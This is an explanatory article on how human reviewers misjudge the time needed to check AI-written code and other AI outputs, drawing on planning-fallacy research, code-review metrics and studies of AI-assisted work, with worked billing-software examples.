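# How human reviewers misjudge the effort needed to verify AI outputs

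## What verification effort is and how errors in estimating it are measured

Verification effort is the work a human reviewer does to decide whether an AI system's output is good enough to accept. The output might be software, a mathematical proof or a claim in a research report. Reviewers and the managers who plan their days usually have to set aside time before they know how hard a check will be. Their estimates can be too high or too low, and the measured size of the error depends on which kind of time someone compares with the estimate.

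In a hypothetical case, an AI coding agent, a program that writes and submits code on its own, proposes a 180-line change to a company's billing software at 9:00 on Monday morning. The engineer assigned to review it glances at the description and allows 30 minutes. She has other work to do first, so she opens the change at 10:32 on Tuesday morning. She finds the code tidy and easy to follow, and approves it at 11:00. The company wants its reviewers to be 95% sure that a change cannot charge a customer twice. To be that sure, she would have needed 70 minutes, mostly to trace what happens when a payment fails halfway.

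Her *forecast time* is 30 minutes, which is how long she expected the check to take before she started. Her *spent time* is 28 minutes, which is how long she worked before stopping. Her *needed time* is 70 minutes, which is how long she would have had to work to reach the stated standard of confidence. The *elapsed time* from submission to decision is 26 hours, nearly all of it waiting. *Felt effort* is how demanding the check seemed to her. It has no natural unit, and here it was low.

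If a reviewer sets aside 30 minutes to check a change and stops after 28, her estimate looks excellent when compared with the time she spent. But if the check needed 70 minutes, she allowed less than half the time required. Nobody could tell from a time log alone whether her estimate was accurate, because she chooses when to stop, and setting aside half an hour gives her a reason to stop after about that long. The log puts at most a lower limit on the time needed, and only if someone knows that she fell short of the standard. A time log can also conceal overestimates. If her next change only renames a variable, she could check it in eight minutes by reading it and running the tests. If she spends the full half-hour anyway, her estimate will again look nearly perfect, although it was almost four times the time needed.

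The time needed to verify an output also depends on the reviewer and the standard they must meet. A colleague who wrote the billing system might need 20 minutes for the same change. Researchers can estimate needed time more closely by planting a known fault and timing how long reviewers take to find it, but ordinary work records do not contain this information.

Review time can change even when the material stays the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Humans had written all the code, but some participants saw a header crediting certain segments to a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same segments without it. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) of looking time on a 25-line segment, about 5 seconds (a third) on an intricate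 six-line segment, and almost nothing on very short code. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps, which shrinks when people read line by line, stayed the same. It is unclear whether the extra time helped, because the researchers did not score how many faults people found. Participants may also have spent some of it comparing the code with the prompt in the header, which 14 of them said they used.

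### Overrun ratio, bias, spread and coverage

The overrun ratio is actual time divided by forecast time, so a value above 1 means the forecaster underestimated. Anyone who reports the ratio has to say whether the actual time is time spent or time needed. For the billing change, the ratio is 0.93 using time spent and 2.33 using time needed.

In the ratio of actual to forecast effort, underestimates can take any value above 1, while overestimates must fall between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric. In base 2, a check that takes twice the forecast effort scores +1, one that takes half scores −1, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

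The choice of measure can change who looks like a good estimator. Few researchers have asked reviewers to forecast how long a check will take and then timed that check alone, so most of the tools for measuring error come from work on software development forecasts. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken object to a common measure that divides the size of the miss by the actual time. With a 30-minute forecast, a job that takes 90 minutes gets an error of 60/90, or 0.67, while a job that takes 10 minutes gets 20/10, or 2. The forecast is wrong by a factor of three in both cases, but the overestimate gets three times the error, so estimators can improve their scores by guessing low. They propose dividing the miss by the smaller of the forecast and the actual time, which gives +2 for the underestimate and −2 for the overestimate.

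Bias is the average error, including its direction, and spread is how much individual errors vary around that average. In the invented figures below, two reviewers each forecast 30 minutes for four checks.

| | Needed times (minutes) | Overrun ratios | Bias (typical ratio) | Spread around it | Total, against 120 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 42, 45, 45, 48 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | about 5% | 180 |
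| Reviewer B | 10, 15, 60, 90 | 0.33, 0.5, 2, 3 | 1.0 | a factor of about 2.5 | 175 |

The bias column is the average of the logarithms, converted back into a ratio, and the spread column is their standard deviation, converted the same way. Reviewer A can easily correct for the bias by multiplying every forecast by 1.5. No multiplier would help Reviewer B, whose forecasts are right on average but badly wrong every time. Yet the two overrun their total hours by nearly the same amount. A check that goes badly can add an hour or more, while one that goes well can save at most the 30 minutes set aside for it. Anyone planning a review budget, meaning the reviewer hours available for a set of outputs, therefore has to look at total minutes as well as logarithms.

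Some of the spread in effort estimates comes from inconsistent forecasters rather than differences in the work. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced professionals estimate programming tasks over three months and quietly repeated six of the tasks. When the same person estimated from the same specification twice, the higher estimate exceeded the lower by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. One participant estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30. Summing the six tasks before comparing reduced the median difference to 36%, because some of the inconsistencies cancelled out. The study had only seven participants, and they were estimating the time to write software, so reviewers may be more or less consistent when estimating a half-hour check.

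A forecast can also be a range. Suppose the billing reviewer says she is 80% sure that each of her next ten checks will take between 20 and 60 minutes. Coverage is the share of checks that fall within the range, and calibration is how closely that share matches the 80% she stated. If six checks fall within the range, coverage is 60% and she looks overconfident. If all ten do, her range may be wider than it needs to be. Ten checks are too few to establish either conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated reviewer would score six or fewer about one time in eight. Width matters too, because a range from five minutes to five hours would include nearly every check but be useless for planning. Jørgensen and colleagues divide the width by the most likely value, which gives (60 − 20)/30, or about 1.3, for a most likely time of 30 minutes.

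People tend to give effort ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment by Connolly and Dean, cited by Jørgensen and colleagues, student programmers gave ranges they were 98% sure of, but the actual effort fell within them only 60% of the time. Training in setting the limits raised that to about 70%. Organisations seldom keep the records needed to detect this problem. Jørgensen and colleagues reviewed more than 100 projects at six organisations and found that about 30% had used ranges for individual activities, and only three projects had recorded actual effort in a way that allowed comparison with the estimates.

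### What code-review studies count

Much of the evidence on checking AI output comes from code review, in which a developer other than the author examines a proposed change before it is merged into the main code. A proposed change is called a "pull request" on GitHub and a "diff" at Meta. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers and lists several measures of review time and activity. If someone merges the billing change at three on Tuesday afternoon, the usual measures give very different results for it.

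| Measure | What it records | Billing change |
|---|---|---|
| Review delay | Submission to first response | 26 hours |
| Review duration | Submission to decision | 26 hours |
| Time to merge | Submission until the code joins the main branch | 30 hours |
| Page time | Time the reviewer has the change open | 28 minutes |
| Feedback size | Number of comments | 0 |
| Review speed | Lines per hour | 386 or 7 |

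None of the rows contains the 70 minutes. The last row has two values because the review rate depends on whether time is counted as her 28 minutes of reviewing or the 26 hours between submission and approval. Dividing 180 lines by 28 minutes gives 386 lines an hour, well over the 200 at which some researchers class an approval as hasty. Someone who had only the submission and approval times would get about 7 lines an hour, which would not look hasty. Review speed doesn't indicate difficulty either. Davila and Nunes report that files with past defects tended to be reviewed at more lines per hour than other files, though one might expect them to need slower review.

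Calendar measures of review time can also disagree. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 350,000 reviews from projects on two review tools, Gerrit and Phabricator. Gerrit projects took much longer to accept a change (a median of 42 hours, against 16 for Phabricator) but slightly less time to merge one (49 hours against 52). By default, Gerrit merges a change automatically once reviewers approve it, whereas on Phabricator a person has to do it. The data contain nothing from before the first response, so a reviewer who read carefully for three hours looks the same as one who forgot about the change. Company definitions add to the inconsistency. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), one Microsoft definition of "code velocity" runs until the change reaches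 customers.

An experiment at Meta separates waiting from work more clearly. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) measured time in review, which includes waiting for a reviewer, and page time, which is how long reviewers spent on the change's page. The experiment covered 12,500 authors, and a randomly chosen half had a named reviewer added to any change they sent to a whole team. Time in review fell by 11.6%, while page time showed no significant change. Reviewers started sooner and, as far as the data show, worked about as long. Meta monitors page time to detect rubber-stamping, which is a reasonable use, but page time leaves out work the reviewer does elsewhere, such as running the code.

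The same caution applies to reports that AI-written code takes longer to review, since a longer review time doesn't imply that each check took more work. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge after management issued a "2x mandate". The number of review rounds stayed flat, and the researchers attributed the delay to a queue that formed because AI had sped up the writing while the supply of reviewers stayed fixed.

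Comment counts don't measure time. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) define review effort as the number of reviews and comments on a change, including bot messages. They found that this count is more closely related to the size of a change than merging delay was in earlier work, and they suggest that the count and the delay measure different things. By their measure, the billing check took almost no effort, because it received a single approval with no comments.

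The meaning of a review comment also depends on who wrote the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) classified human comments in repositories with both AI-written and human-written changes in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. About 26% of the comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included both brief remarks like "thanks" and detailed criticism. A long thread can therefore contain many instructions to an agent and little checking.

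Surveys can measure perceived effort and priorities, which logs miss. The 239 respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked eight review activities by the time each takes. For AI-written changes, writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower and coordinating with other people ranked 0.38 places higher. These ranks show only relative time, so total review time could have doubled or halved without changing them. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), researchers asked developers how difficult they found their volume of reviews. Of 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and the results did not support the idea that this removes the difficulty. Reviewers may find the volume difficult because more changes arrive or because each takes longer, and their answers don't show which.

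### Oversight, and whether checking is easier than producing

These distinctions matter beyond code review, including in scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. For instance, a reviewer might read a second AI system's critique of the work or judge a debate between two AI systems. The reviewer still has to read and weigh the critique or debate, and whoever designs the procedure has to guess how long that will take.

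Red-teaming is the deliberate search of a system for harmful behaviour or security flaws. The search has no fixed endpoint, so the time needed depends on how long the team would have to search without finding anything before that result became reassuring. The team also needs time to confirm each suspected flaw.

A missed error is a faulty output that the reviewer accepts, such as a billing change that charges someone twice. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects correct work or reports a flaw that isn't there. Checking too briefly can cause either mistake, because a hurried reviewer may overlook a fault or reject correct code that she didn't have time to understand.

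Many plans for overseeing AI rest on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, while confirming a finished grid takes a minute or two. Computer scientists also study a large class of problems in which a proposed answer is quick to check even when no quick way to find one is known. But "quick" there describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and the answer must be in a form that can be tested mechanically. A billing change has no such test for double charging. A reviewer can reject the change after finding one clear fault, but must rule out every fault the standard covers before accepting it.

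Even where the assumption holds, it tells us only that checking takes less time than writing, not how long either takes. Suppose a colleague would have needed two working days, or 16 hours, to write the billing change by hand. A 70-minute check and a seven-hour check are both much faster than that, but if the check takes seven hours, a 30-minute forecast is wrong by a factor of 14. The assumption also compares checking with the time a human author would need. If the agent wrote the change in four minutes, even a 30-minute check would take longer than writing it did.

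## Why people expect checking to be quick

The engineer in the billing example estimated how long her check would take before she knew what the code did when a payment failed halfway, which was the slowest part to check. Reviewers often lack such details when they make an estimate, so they imagine how the check will go. Research on how people forecast their own work suggests that these estimates will usually be too short, although in some conditions people guess too long.

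### Planning from the case at hand

The planning fallacy is people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traced the habit to the kind of information people rely on. Singular information describes the case itself, such as the billing change's 180 lines and tidy description. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how long the engineer's last 40 checks of payment code took. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and forecast by thinking through the parts of the job in front of them.

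This method produces forecasts that are too short, rather than wrong in either direction, because a plan usually describes a job that goes well. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Similarly, suppose the billing check takes 30 minutes if all goes well, but eight separate problems, such as a test that won't run or a setting that nobody documented, could each delay the engineer by another half-hour. If each has an independent 10% chance, she has a 57% chance of meeting at least one, and the average check takes 54 minutes. She could still forecast 30 minutes after considering all eight and correctly judging each one unlikely.

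Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding a safety margin seldom corrects a low estimate, because people start from a figure that assumes nothing will go wrong and don't raise it enough. Knowing the case in detail can make the estimate worse, since the details make the case seem unlike earlier ones.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the size of the error. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students forecast 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. That average excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also forecast when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. Those forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them. The forecasts were still informative, because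 students who named later dates generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77).

The thesis study measured calendar days, which are closer to elapsed time than to time spent working. A student could work exactly the hours she had planned and still miss her predicted date because she started late. The study is better evidence of how people forecast than of how far a half-hour check is likely to overrun.

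In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to name a piece of schoolwork and a chore, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, the schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the chores took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students were on average 74% sure they would finish their schoolwork by the date they gave, but 37% did. Students who knew the researchers would compare their forecasts with the outcomes were just as optimistic as the rest.

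Deadlines had more influence on when students finished than on when they expected to finish. Those with an outside deadline for their schoolwork predicted they would finish in 5.9 days, had 12.9 days available and took 11.0. A release date might similarly lead a reviewer to finish just before it, whatever she predicted.

The researchers also recorded another group of students thinking aloud as they made their forecasts. About 71% of their remarks were about plans for the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about things that might go wrong. These students took 7.1 days against a forecast of 6.0, a smaller overrun than before, possibly because they had written down their deadline just before forecasting. Students who mentioned the past were not noticeably more accurate. This counts against the idea that people underestimate because they neglect the past, but so few students mentioned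 it that the comparison is weak. A further experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled what students thought about. When students had to connect their past experience with the forecast, the bias disappeared.

People also explain away their past overruns. When asked about an earlier project that had finished late, the students tended to blame outside, temporary causes. If last week's check took two hours because the test server was down, a reviewer can dismiss it in the same way, though some other delay may be just as likely this week.

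In Buehler and colleagues' last study, the bias reversed when people forecast for someone else. Observers overestimated how long other students would take, and they made more use of those students' past record. A team lead who plans other people's checks might therefore allow too much time, even though the reviewers themselves would allow too little. But this may not hold for a team lead with a long queue of changes, who has a stake in the answer that the observers did not have.

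Some evidence suggests that such incentives matter. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate tasks partly because expecting an easy one is pleasant, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. In the experiments it draws on, paying people for accurate forecasts reduced the bias, and paying them to finish quickly increased it. If that carries over to reviewing, rewarding fast approvals will also shorten forecasts. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

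### Remembering past checks as shorter than they were

Looking back at earlier checks helps reviewers forecast the next one only if they remember correctly how long those checks took. The psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed that people base their forecasts on memories of past tasks but remember those tasks as having taken less time than they did. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of her last five checks but remembers them as taking about 40 minutes, she will forecast 40 minutes for the next one and believe that her experience supports the estimate.

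*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) found that people predicted a task's duration more accurately when they were told how long it had actually taken them or other people. This fits the idea that predictions are wrong because people misremember how long past tasks took. It doesn't rule out the idea that people ignore past durations, because giving someone a figure also draws attention to it.

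The two accounts differ on unfamiliar work. If people ignore the past, they should be most optimistic about a new kind of task, because they have no experience to correct their plans. If people rely on memories that understate how long tasks took, newcomers have no such memories to mislead them. Newcomers to a task often overestimate how long it will take, which favours the memory account. But the same person could make both errors, and a reviewer new to AI-written code is only partly a newcomer, since she may base her forecast on years of checking colleagues' code.

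Task length also affects how people estimate duration. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting from one to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both before and after doing them. A reviewer with a morning of one-line fixes and one difficult change might therefore allow too much time for each fix and too little for the difficult change.

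### Forecasts for short tasks done with AI

None of the research described so far involved AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared forecast and actual times for small tasks that people did either alone or with a chatbot. It reports three studies, with plans registered in advance. The studies had 2,691 participants, but 307 people took part in both halves of the second study, so there were at most 2,384 different people. The 24 tasks were an easy and a harder version of 12 types, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and adding two numbers or seven. Every task takes less than five minutes without help.

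In the second study, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and forecast how much time and effort each would take. Another 1,001 people did four tasks each while a hidden timer ran. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or to use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they had to prompt at least once per task. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers from the analysis. Felt effort in the table is an average of ratings from 1 to 7.

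| | Forecast time | Actual time | Overrun ratio | Forecast felt effort | Reported felt effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | 0.95 | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Working with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People accurately forecast how long tasks would take without AI, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasters and the people who did the tasks were mostly different, so the ratios compare group averages and don't show how wrong any one person's forecast was.

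The general pattern for short tasks doesn't explain this result. Most of these tasks took under two minutes, the range in which Roy and Christenfeld found that people overestimate how long a task will take. Forecasts for working alone also tended to be slightly too long, by about nine seconds on the easy versions. Only the forecasts for AI-assisted work were far too short.

People were right to expect AI to save time on some of the tasks. It cut 89 seconds from writing a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds from tidying a long passage. It made six of the 24 tasks faster and five slower. Across the easy versions, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without it.

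Yu and colleagues also found that people working with AI spent 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds dealing with the response. Together these account for nearly all of the 86.2-second total, and the researchers give no separate figure for waiting. Prompting alone took longer than the 43 seconds people had forecast for the whole task, so even someone who planned to accept the answer unread would have exceeded the forecast. The researchers did not ask participants to forecast the parts separately, so it is unclear whether they mainly overlooked the prompting or the reading.

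The 37.6 seconds is the study's closest measure of checking time, but only a rough one, since it presumably includes entering the final answer as well as reading the response. Participants didn't have to reach any set level of confidence, and most adults can see at once whether 27 and 56 add up to 83. Looking for a double charge in billing code takes a reviewer much longer, and there is no obvious point at which the check is finished.

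People were much more optimistic about AI than about human help. Some of the forecasters estimated how long the tasks would take with help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected this help to cut the time from 94 seconds to 83.2, a saving of about 11 seconds, compared with nearly 56 for AI. Nobody then did the tasks with a human helper, so the accuracy of the forecasts for human help is unknown.

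In the first study, forecasters said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but 498 people who were free to choose used it for 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of people did. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, which may have encouraged them. If the same happens at work, a manager who asks staff how much they will use AI will plan for too few outputs to check, as well as too little time for each.

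Experience with AI did not correct the expectation of speed. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, which put their beliefs further from the truth, since people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. However, the researchers measured this belief with an agreement rating minutes later and did not collect a second set of forecasts in seconds. They also acknowledge that people may have kept using AI out of inertia.

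The same team reported a similar experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), with 401 people in the forecasting sample and 836 in the sample that did the tasks. The main result was the same. People forecast their unaided times accurately, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than expected. The sample sizes and some tasks differ between the two projects (ten Olympic medallists instead of five), so they didn't simply use the same data. But both recruited through Prolific, and neither paper states whether they shared participants, so adding the 1,237 people to the 2,691 could count some twice.

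### Mistaking ease for speed

In this companion experiment, Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. AI lowered felt effort by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale, but average completion times did not differ significantly. Across tasks, time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by making an AI-assisted task more tiresome and seeing whether people predicted it would take longer.

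Polished writing could have the same effect on someone about to check an AI's output. When a person's report is muddled, the reasoning behind it often is too, so readers learn to treat clear prose as a sign that there will be little to sort out. That sign is less reliable with language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. The billing engineer's change was easy to follow, so the code was quick to read, but tracing a failed payment took no less time. However, the labels in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment suggest that some reviewers slow down when they know that AI wrote something. Neither of Yu and colleagues' projects varied how polished the AI's answers were, so the effect of fluency on forecasts remains a conjecture here.

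In one task in the companion experiment, people had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example about rain, sun and rainbows. GPT-4o tended to give wordy answers full of symbols, and one participant asked it for simpler terms. Dealing with the response took 114 seconds longer than writing the prompt. Forecasters had expected AI to save more than two minutes on this problem, but it added nearly two minutes instead. Little of that was waiting, since the model took an average of 2.89 seconds to respond across all tasks. People spent the extra time understanding what it had written, which is much of what a reviewer has to do.

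Reviewers may also overestimate how well they understand what they are checking. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how the devices work. The billing engineer might feel that she knows how the payment system works until she has to explain what it does after a failed payment. If she estimates the checking time before trying to explain this, her estimate will leave out the time she needs to learn what she doesn't know. Rozenblit and Keil measured understanding, not time, so the effect on her estimate is an inference.

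### What experienced developers expected

Participants in Yu and colleagues' studies were members of the public doing trivial tasks for a survey. Professionals might do better in work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their trial used tools from February to June 2025. AI coding tools have changed a great deal since, so the slowdown it found is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still informative.

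Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

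Like the thesis students, the developers were still fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Their main error was about how AI would change the total time. Neglect of the past alone doesn't easily explain their belief afterwards, since they had just done the work. They seem to have misjudged the time as it passed or misremembered it later, which is closer to the memory account.

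Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of developers' work in roughly ten-second steps. In 44 recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three-quarters of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

On these averages, the developers would have expected a task that needs 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, and it would have taken 119. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9 per cent of that time, or roughly 11 minutes, so even if the developers had allowed nothing for this work, it would explain only about a quarter of the 43-minute difference. The true share for checking could be higher, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately and some of that was surely checking AI-written code, or lower, because the developers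 presumably expected to do some reviewing. The share can't be determined from the trial because the developers forecast only whole tasks. The 119 minutes also excludes the time of the colleague who reviewed the finished change.

In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up that began in August 2025, used newer tools, and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

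Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

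METR also reports that developers often worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. The same problem affects any attempt to time a check. Suppose a developer starts an agent at two o'clock, reads half of another agent's change, answers a question from the first agent and finishes reading at four. The elapsed time is easy to find, but it is hard to tell how much of it she spent on the check, and a forecast of checking time can't be scored without that figure.

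Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR prefers to ask about value because people may use AI to quickly do things that otherwise weren't worth doing. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

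A threefold speed-up means a task takes 67% less time, well beyond the 38% at the favourable end of the returning developers' interval. Some of that difference may be real, because the survey reached different people doing different work and the follow-up trial was missing many of AI's keenest users. But the respondents were comparing their month with an imagined one without AI, and nobody timed their work. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both were overstating the gain.

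METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their answers because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. METR weakly favours that explanation, but thinks its staff may have given the old result too much weight, or that their work may gain less from AI.

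## What checking AI-written code takes

The developers in METR's 2025 trial checked AI output as a small part of a larger task, but for a reviewer who receives a finished change, checking is the whole job. It has roughly six steps: working out what the change is for, reading it, tracing its effects on other code, judging the tests, running the code, and requesting fixes and checking them. Before she starts, she can see only how much there is to read, so a forecast based on the size of the change is least accurate when the other steps take most of the time.

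### The steps of a review

A reviewer can't judge whether code is right until she knows what it is supposed to do. How long she needs to learn this depends on the written description and on whether the author can answer questions about the code. She can read the description before she estimates the review time, but she won't know how well the author understands the change until she asks. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 47% of respondents said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before AI-assisted coding, and 20% said more often. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, against 26% who said less often, and 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. A reviewer who assumes a full description means a quick check may therefore allow too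 little time. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

Reading time grows with the number of lines and files, which review tools display. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written C++ changes at a large company that the paper does not name, though the researchers work at Google. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines and touched three files, against 33 lines and two files for human-written changes. Individual AI-generated functions were slightly shorter than human-written ones and had the same median complexity score. But the AI-generated code used about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to standard libraries, so reviewers more often have to work through a loop where they might have recognised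 a familiar function.

Guidance from before AI coding estimated review time from the size of a change. It was written for formal inspections with meetings and assigned roles, which lighter reviews later replaced. At 200 lines an hour, the speed above which an approval counted as hasty, the median AI-generated change in Tran and colleagues' data would take 27 minutes to read and the median human-written one 10. Developers also spent less total time on review before AI coding. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites earlier research in which Microsoft developers averaged four hours of review a week, while the median respondent to the 2026 survey reported six to ten. However, the 2026 survey went only to people who had commented on code in the previous six weeks, which probably raised the figure.

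A fixed rate assumes that every line deserves similar attention. Reviewers used to adjust their pace based on what they knew about the author, slowing down when a colleague was inexperienced or tended to rush. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which describes a study with 17 practitioners and a follow-up survey of 43, argues that reviewers lose this guide with language models, which present a routine login check and a risky database change with the same apparent confidence. JetBrains sells programming tools, but a developer interviewed for *Level Up!* had the same complaint, saying that colleagues whose code usually worked used to get a lighter review, but now every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

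Tracing is harder to forecast than reading, because a review page shows the changed lines but not the code that depends on them. Another developer in those interviews described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a new fault in how people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix. How long tracing takes depends on how much other code relies on the changed lines and how well the reviewer knows that code. She knows roughly where her own knowledge ends but has to guess how much code relies on the change.

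Reviewers often decide how far to trace a change's effects before they have looked at it. In GitHub's marketing document *The executive's guide*, one senior engineer describes using GitHub's website for light reviews and a full code editor for reviews that consider a change's effects elsewhere. A reviewer who opens the website is in effect predicting that there will be little to trace.

A reviewer can see at once whether the tests pass, but she has to read them and think of cases they leave out to learn whether they would fail if the code were wrong. The developers surveyed reported no clear effect of AI on this step: 34% said changes lacked evidence of adequate testing more often than before, and 34% said less often.

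Running the code takes machine time and preparation. Earlier runs predict the machine time fairly well, but they predict the preparation badly when a fault appears only under unusual conditions. The reviewer can do other work while a test runs, so running the code often adds more to elapsed time than to the reviewer's working time. Some runs have to be repeated. In Tran and colleagues' data, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones.

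Reviewers can't know in advance how many rounds of fixes a change will need, because that depends on what the other steps uncover. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated changes went through 1.24 times as many review rounds. A reviewer who imagines the check as a single reading leaves the later rounds out of her estimate.

### A two-line change and a 1,400-line change

Suppose the AI agent at the billing company proposes changing two lines of code so that the software tries a failed payment three times instead of once. The engineer reads the lines in a minute, but she also has to find out what happens if the payment provider takes the money and its reply gets lost. The provider ignores a repeated request only if it carries the same reference number as the original. She traces the number to its source and finds that the software creates a new one for every attempt, so the provider would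 charge the customer twice. The tests pass anyway, because the imitation provider they use always replies. She simulates a lost reply, sees the double charge, asks for a fix and checks it.

The agent's next change renames a field in 210 files and alters 1,400 lines. It made the edits with a 20-line script, which it attached. The engineer reads the script, runs it on the old code and confirms that the result matches the proposed change exactly. She then searches for the old name in places the script could have missed, such as database queries.

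| Step | Two-line change (minutes) | 1,400-line change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the intent | 10 | 2 |
| Read the change | 1 | 5 |
| Trace its effects | 45 | 3 |
| Judge the tests | 12 | 1 |
| Run the code | 17 | 4 |
| Request fixes and check again | 15 | 0 |
| Needed time | 100 | 15 |
| Forecast at 200 lines an hour | 0.6 | 420 |

These invented times illustrate how a change's size can lead reviewers to badly underestimate or overestimate the time needed to check it. The overrun ratio is about 167 for the two-line change and 0.04 for the renaming.

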